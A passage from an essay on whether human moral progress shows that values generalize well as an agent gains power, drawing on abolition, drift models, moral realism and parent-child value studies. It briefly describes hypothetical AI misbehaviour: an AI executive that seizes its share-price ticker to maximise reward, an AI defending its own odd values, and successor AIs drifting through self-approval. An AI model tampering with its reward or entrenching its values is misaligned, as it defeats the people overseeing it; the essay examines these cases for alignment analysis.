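Slavery eventually became illegal everywhere, but this is weaker evidence that abolition was inevitable than it seems. Britain used its navy and treaties to press other countries to give up the slave trade, so their decisions were not independent. Industrialization didn't make slavery useless either, since Nazi Germany had more than seven million foreign workers in 1944, most of them forced. MacAskill seems right that abolition could have come much later. It is harder to say whether it could have failed altogether, because we have only one history to examine and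 slaves would have kept rebelling.

### What widened the circle

Power might widen concern by making kindness cheap. Suppose an agent values each further unit of resources less as it grows richer, in proportion to 1/*W*, where *W* is its wealth. A stranger with wealth *V* benefits in proportion to 1/*V*, and the agent gives the stranger's welfare a weight *w* compared with its own. It will share when

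*W* > *V*/*w*.

An agent that gives a stranger's welfare one-thousandth the weight of its own starts to share once it is a thousand times as rich as the stranger, but an agent that gives it no weight never shares, however rich it becomes. Greater wealth therefore makes an agent more willing to share only with those it already cares about at least a little, and only if its own desires are satiable.

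The link between tolerance and better living conditions fits this explanation, as does Gwern's suggestion that the United States stopped executing traitors because it became too secure to fear them. Abolition fits it badly, because Britain spent heavily on it. The government paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of its annual spending, and gave the enslaved nothing. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that suppressing the slave trade cost Britain almost 2 per cent of its national income a year for 60 years. The treatment of farmed animals also fits badly, since rising wealth has mostly increased the number people kill.

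The survey evidence that moral concern widens when it requires less sacrifice also comes from security that whole societies share. Alexander and colleagues found that a society's secularism predicted a person's tolerance better than the person's own secularism did, and they think opportunities work the same way. An AI that became powerful while everyone else stayed weak would have an advantage that others lack, which in their account does less to widen concern than shared security does.

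Singer attributes the widening of moral concern mainly to reasoning. People who have to justify their conduct to their group learn to appeal to impartial standards, and consistency then pushes them to apply those standards to outsiders. Strimling and colleagues tested a related theory on 33 moral issues in 94 societies. They asked 965 Greeks and Americans which arguments supported each side of an issue, and found that opinion had tended to move towards the side with better arguments from harm, fairness and liberty (a correlation of 0.63). The participants gave their ratings after much of the change had happened, so some may have found the winning side's arguments better because it had won.

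In the model behind this theory, only arguments from harm, fairness and liberty move liberals, while conservatives respond equally to arguments from loyalty, authority and purity. Let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the opinion that harm, fairness and liberty favour. At each step, the conservative share changes by

*dsq*(*l* − *c*),

where *d* is the chance of hearing an argument, *s* is the chance that it persuades and *q* is the proportion of liberals. Conservatives follow the liberals they talk to, and if there are no liberals, they don't move at all. So reasoning would widen a powerful agent's concern only if arguments about harm or fairness already had some hold on it, and if it kept listening. Singer's starting point, the need to justify oneself to others, might disappear altogether for an agent that nobody could question.

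Excluded groups have often widened moral concern by gaining power of their own. Haitians fought for their freedom, and colonised peoples across Asia and Africa forced empires to leave. Women campaigned for the vote and then used it. This explanation has the bleakest implication for premise 4, because an agent whose power grew while humans gained none would never face such pressure.

But this can't be the whole explanation. No enslaved person sat in the Parliament that ended the British slave trade, and the animals that Britain began to protect from cruelty in 1822 had no power. Some of the strong took the side of the weak and persuaded or outvoted the rest. A single agent has no rival faction to do this, unless its own values can do so. If Turner is right that a mind contains many shards, one that cared about people could weigh against plans that harmed them, much as abolitionists opposed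 the planters. But that shard would have to exist before the agent became powerful, and be strong enough to outweigh the others.

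## Whether human values can be judged by human standards without circularity

People who call the abolition of slavery progress are judging it by values that abolition helped to give them. Premise 2, that human values generalize sensibly to new situations, has the same problem, because the people judging what is sensible are the ones whose values generalized. If their values had generalized differently, they would probably have called that sensible too.

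### Values named after the fact

A commenter on Turner and Pope's 2022 essay objected that human values look stable mainly because humans are so limited, and that people call whichever parts of themselves have stayed the same their "values". The commenter compared this to an AI chief executive whose reward is the company's share price, as shown on a ticker. While the AI is weak, it can raise the price only by making the company more valuable. Once it is powerful enough, it takes over the ticker. Anyone who cared about the company would think the AI had gone wrong, but its new behaviour fits the reward perfectly.

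The commenter thought contraception had done something similar to people, who used to value sex and children more or less together. A survey before contraception existed would have produced mixed answers about whether sex without children was good. Anyone who now claims that people's "true" values survived the change has to interpret those answers selectively.

Turner replied that the two desires probably came from different past rewards, so nothing like wireheading had happened. He also imagined having pills that could change his values in any way, and understanding what each would do, and asked whether he would really choose one that left his new values almost completely at odds with his old ones. Presumably he would not, but the objection is about many small changes, not one large one. Somebody who would refuse to replace all their values might agree to replace a random 1 per cent of them.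 If they agreed a hundred times, only about 37 per cent of the original values would be left.

Turner's better reply is that he only wants to study how people form values, which he can do without judging whether modern values are good. But the wider argument depends on that judgment, because an AI whose values carried over faithfully to new situations could still be terrible.

### How random drift can look like progress

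Anyone who accepts the mainstream moral views of their own time will think those views are closer to the truth than earlier ones. Schwitzgebel (2025) writes in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* that this is nearly true by definition, and that a Spartan warrior or a Virginian planter would have thought the same about his own society. The economist Robin Hanson writes in *Most Progress Not In Morals* that societies tend to see the changes that led to their current norms as enormously important and good.

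A simple model shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a society's morality consists of many yes-or-no values, and each one flips with probability *p* in every generation, for no reason at all. A value from *t* generations ago matches today's if it has flipped an even number of times since then. The expected share of matching values is

(1 + (1 − 2*p*)^*t*) / 2.

If *p* is 0.05, the past looks like this:

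| Generations ago | Expected agreement with the present |
|---|---|
| 40 | 51% |
| 20 | 56% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 1 | 95% |

A historian in this society would find that people 20 generations ago agreed with her hardly more often than a coin toss would, and that every later period came closer to her views. She might well describe this as steady progress towards moral truth, although the model has no tendency towards any particular values. The formula works equally well forwards in time, so someone living 20 generations ago who could see the future would see values move steadily away from their own, and could describe the same history as a long decline.

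In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson remarks that people who reach old age find that even their culture's deepest values seem to have changed. At the rate in the table, a person who lived through three generations of change would disagree with the young about roughly one value in seven.

### Telling drift from progress

Schwitzgebel proposes a way to test whether societies' values move towards moral truth or drift at random. He imagines 26 values, each of which a society can hold to a degree between −1 and +1. Suppose the correct degree for one of them is +0.8. If societies move towards moral truth, those near +0.8 should tend to stay there, and one that starts at −0.6 should gradually move up, with some setbacks. If values drift at random, no position should be hard to leave, and different cultures should not keep moving in the same direction. The test would require surveying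 many cultures over centuries or even millennia, which would be very hard to do well.

Slavery roughly illustrates the result. If countries' values flipped at random and independently, about half of all countries would permit slavery at any given time, but no country's law permits it now. Many countries abolished it under British pressure, but even if only ten decided for themselves, the chance that random flipping would put all ten on the same side is 1 in 512. Drift alone is therefore a poor explanation of abolition. It is harder to rule out for tolerance, on which countries have been moving apart.

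A lasting trend may not lead to anything good. One of Schwitzgebel's readers suggested that moral change might have momentum, so that a society that happens to start moving in some direction tends to keep going. The change would look like progress from inside the society, so Schwitzgebel agreed that comparing cultures would be a better test. Another reader pointed out that large cooperating groups tend to defeat smaller ones, so wider loyalties might spread whether or not they are right. The philosopher François Kammerer suggested that the trend might simply reflect the dominance of capitalism.

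Hanson thinks steady trends count against the idea that societies are learning moral truths. In *Testing Moral Progress*, he replies to the philosopher Michael Huemer, who defends moral realism, the view that some moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks. Hanson argues that a rational person's estimate should not move in a predictable direction, because someone who can predict where it is going should already have moved it there. So if societies were learning rationally, their moral views would change in unpredictable directions. This is correct for ideal learners, but real societies may learn slowly. If each generation moves only a fifth of the way from its parents' opinion to the one the evidence supports, opinion will move in one direction for generations and still be approaching the truth.

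Hanson's own explanation involves wealth. Richer nations tend to share a set of values, nations adopt more of them as they get richer, and unusual jumps in wealth go with unusual jumps in these values. Within a nation, however, the people who hold them most strongly are not richer on average. The pattern also has exceptions, such as the slight fall in China's support for freedom and equality during its economic boom. If Hanson is broadly right, the trend is evidence about what wealth does to human societies, and it would have looked much the same whether or not there were moral truths to discover.

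### Survival as an outside standard

One way to escape the circle is to judge values by something other than moral opinion. Hanson's proposal comes from his theory of cultural drift, set out in *Our Big Oops* (2025). He argues that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that rarely changed, and when one adopted harmful norms, its neighbours soon replaced it. Now most of the world copies a single elite culture, war and famine hardly ever destroy a culture, and people admire activists who change its norms quickly. He expects those norms to drift away from what helps a culture survive. Some of the drift is random, and some is a return to forager ways, with more leisure and promiscuity, less religion, and fewer children.

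He predicts that small, fertile religious groups such as the Amish, who have been doubling every 20 years, will eventually take over. A group of 400,000 people that kept doubling at that rate for 300 years would number about 13 billion.

In *Your Conscience Is Not a Moral Oracle*, Hanson rejects conscience as a judge of these changes. He thinks moral feelings come mostly from people's genes, parents and teachers, so they show only that a view has lasted. He would instead judge moral views by how well they help their holders survive and spread. This test avoids the circularity, since anybody can count descendants without consulting their conscience. But it measures the wrong thing for premise 4, because a society of slaveholders or an AI that replaced humanity could be very good at surviving and spreading.

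Hanson cares about survival because a lineage that dies out can't achieve anything else. That makes survival a means to other values and leaves open what they should be. He also makes an exception for the "easy truth" that suffering tends to be bad, which people presumably know from the feelings he tells them to distrust.

His work on drift raises an awkward question, which Carlsmith discusses. If people fear AIs because an AI's values might differ from theirs, why don't they fear their own distant descendants as much? Part of the answer is that those descendants will live after today's people have died, whereas an AI might kill people who are alive now. But people who object to the values themselves, and not to the killing, have less of an answer.

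### Whether the judge can also be on trial

C. S. Lewis thought that anyone who didn't believe in an objective moral law could not escape the circle. In *The Abolition of Man*, which Carlsmith examines at length, Lewis calls this law the Tao and argues that cultures everywhere have recognised it in broadly similar forms. He then imagines a generation of "conditioners" who can decide the values of everyone born after them. He argues that if they have stopped believing in the Tao, they cannot appeal to duty when choosing those values, because they must also decide whether people should go on feeling duty at all.

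For a moral realist, judging past values by present ones is no more circular than judging past astronomy by present astronomy, because both judgements, though they may be mistaken, are about something outside the person making them. But realists have to explain how people could know moral truths if those truths play no part in causing their beliefs. Carlsmith considers this the strongest objection to realism, though he takes realism seriously and notes that similar puzzles arise about mathematics and consciousness.

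Realism also doesn't guarantee that people have been getting closer to the truth, because moral truths could exist and powerful agents could still ignore them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* describes an Enlightenment account on which history has its own goal and progress towards freedom is inevitable, but a realist can reject that account.

Some standards also don't depend on moral truths, such as whether a change made people's values more coherent, better informed or more impartial. Almost any agent would accept coherence as a standard, but it excludes very little, since a paperclip maximizer can be perfectly coherent. Being better informed is a more useful standard. The students who felt less concern for cows after eating beef had learned nothing new about cows, so their change of view looks suspect whatever one's morality. Impartiality excludes a great deal, including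 slavery, but a Spartan would have rejected it as a standard, so anyone who relies on it is again judging by their own values.

A process that passes these tests in one case can fail them in another. A contributor to one discussion of moral progress suggested that acceptance of gay people might have spread because people in rich societies gain status by holding views that sound kind. The contributor welcomed the result but didn't trust the process, since it could just as easily spread harmful views that sound kind.

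Anti-realists, who deny that there are mind-independent moral truths, can accept that they have only their own standards to judge by. Carlsmith, who leans towards anti-realism, defends this position. Suppose the conditioners ask themselves whether to stop loving joy and start loving rocks and suffering. They can refuse because the change would lead to a world full of rocks and suffering, which they don't want. Lewis would object that they are using their love of joy to justify keeping it. Carlsmith replies that people are part of nature and so have to judge themselves, and that they are confused only if they imagine that some higher authority has approved their choice.

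This seems right as an account of how to choose. But an AI that loved rocks and suffering could use the same reasoning to keep its own values. So anti-realists can approve of how human values have turned out, but their approval is not evidence that the same process would produce good values in another kind of mind.

When people judge human values by their own standards, their disapproval is stronger evidence than their approval, because they have reason to judge themselves favourably. For example, people who want animals protected but buy meat from factory farms fail a standard they set themselves, and circularity cannot explain that failure.

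### Whether earlier people would have approved

Another possible judge is someone who lived before the change. If well-informed people in 1700 would have welcomed modern values, their approval would come from values that existed before the change.

John Newton captained slave ships and later came to oppose the slave trade. He had seen its cruelty at first hand, yet he published his attack on it only in 1788, more than 30 years after he left the sea. The facts alone were evidently not enough to persuade him quickly. During those years he lived among other Christians whose views were also changing, so it is hard to tell whether he followed his old values to a new conclusion or gradually acquired new values.

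The same problem affects the imaginary version of the test. A visitor from 1700 who spent 20 years in a modern city might come to approve of it, but 20 years in Sparta might have made them approve of Sparta. A fairer test would also check whether modern people who fully understood the past would choose to return to its values. The rejection of slavery does well on this test, since hardly anybody who learns how slavery worked comes to favour it.

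Other changes are less clearly improvements. In one essay on moral progress, an imagined visitor from the past admits that modern society is fairer and more efficient, but asks why it had to make everyone so supine. People disagree about the right balance between pride and humility, or between honesty and tact, and it isn't obvious that more information would settle these disagreements.

### Whether children turn out as their parents hoped

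Parents are in some ways the closest human equivalent of AI developers. They want their children to hold certain values, try to instil them, and can see at least some of the results. *Parent-Child Value Similarity in Families with Young Children* (Döring, Makarova and colleagues, 2017) measured both the values parents wanted for their children and the values the children held. In 261 Swiss families, children aged seven to nine ranked 20 pictures of things a person might find important, such as helping others or being rich and powerful. Their parents filled in a questionnaire about the same kinds of values, first for themselves and then with the answers they would want their child to give. In the averages below, zero is the importance a person gives to values overall.

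| Type of value | What parents wanted | What children reported |
|---|---|---|
| Caring for other people and nature | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Independence and new experiences | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Rules, tradition and security | −0.30 | 0.02 |
| Power and achievement | −0.56 | −0.54 |

On average, these parents got roughly what they wanted. Their children put caring for others first and power last, as the parents had hoped, but cared more about rules than the parents wished. The correlation between the two columns is 0.92, which is a crude measure because it rests on only four pairs of numbers. Also, a child who ranks helping others highly in a classroom may not behave that way at home.

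Individual parents seem to have had much less influence. The average correlation between a child's values and a parent's was 0.53 in Switzerland and 0.46 in a second sample of 157 German families. After Döring and colleagues subtracted the national average from each parent's scores, the correlations fell to 0.09 and 0.06. A parent whose values were unusual for their country was not much more likely to have a child who shared them. This fits the twin studies, in which growing up in the same family usually had little effect.

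Results elsewhere vary. *Personal values and involvement in problem behaviors among Bahamian early adolescents* found few significant correlations between parents' and children's values, all between −0.14 and 0.12. *Satisfaction-Related Well-Being Among Working Young Adults and Their Parents* cites a meta-analysis that found moderate similarity in attitudes to work. Omnicuris, a site for health professionals, summarises a study of 1,055 Chinese parent-child pairs, which found that real pairs were more alike than randomly matched ones. Concern for others may pass down more reliably than ambition. *Parental Values and Children's Resilience* describes a study of 98 East German families in which such concern was more stable between generations than the desire for power and achievement.

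Similarity is an imperfect sign that parents have passed on their values. *Parent–Child Value Similarity* points out that similarity also reflects shared genes, shared surroundings and children's influence on their parents. Children can also agree with their parents by accident. Dolan (2020), in *Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children*, reports a study of 4,852 American parent-child pairs by Peter Hatemi and Christopher Ojeda. About 28 per cent of the children were wrong about which party their parent supported, and 35 per cent rejected the party they thought their parent supported. If these were independent, about 47 per cent would have correctly identified their parent's party and adopted it. About 10 per cent would have misidentified the party and rejected the one they thought it was, and some of those would have ended up in their parent's party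 by mistake.

Values could change completely over many generations even if every generation of parents were pleased with its children. In the drift model, parents and children agree on 95 per cent of values, which most parents would probably consider a success. After twenty generations, agreement with the first generation falls to 56 per cent. Something similar could happen if AIs train their own successors and each approves of the next.

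Parents also face the problem, raised by Carlsmith, that young children don't yet have settled values. A parent who teaches a child to share can't first check whether the child would endorse sharing on reflection, because there may be no fact about that yet. The child will probably grow up to approve of the lesson, but if the parents had taught it to despise sharing, it might have approved of that too. The grown child's approval is therefore circular in the same way as a society's approval of its own history, and the parents' satisfaction is the more independent test.

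### Who takes the developer's place

Developers can judge an AI by their own standards without circularity, because they are evaluating the AI's values, not their own. If they wanted an honest AI and got a dishonest one, the training failed, and they can know that without settling whether moral realism is true. But modern people who look back on moral history with approval are using the values it produced to judge those same values, like an AI that inspects itself after training. A paperclip maximizer would also approve of how its own values had turned out.

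The human case is a fair test only if someone else takes the developer's place. Natural selection is a poor candidate because it has no wishes, and using genetic fitness in their place would make contraception count as a failure. Parents are a better candidate, and the Swiss results are mildly encouraging, but those parents had society's help and none of the children had power.

For premise 4, the best judges are probably the people whom a newly powerful person could harm. Their verdict isn't circular, because their values aren't the ones being judged. They don't need a sophisticated moral theory either. The villagers of the Congo Free State could condemn Leopold's rule by almost any standard that humans have ever held, and so could most Belgians once they learned what was happening. The circularity objection is therefore weak against the minimum standard of safety, which is that a ruler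 doesn't kill or enslave anybody. It is much more serious for the claim that a ruler would bring about a near-best future, because people's standards for that differ widely and each person is likely to favour their own.

A powerful enough ruler could also choose the judges. Carlsmith mentions a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all deeply loyal to his regime. Everyone alive would then approve of how things had gone, but their approval would be very weak evidence that things had gone well. The judges therefore have to include the people who were alive before he took power, even if none of them survive.
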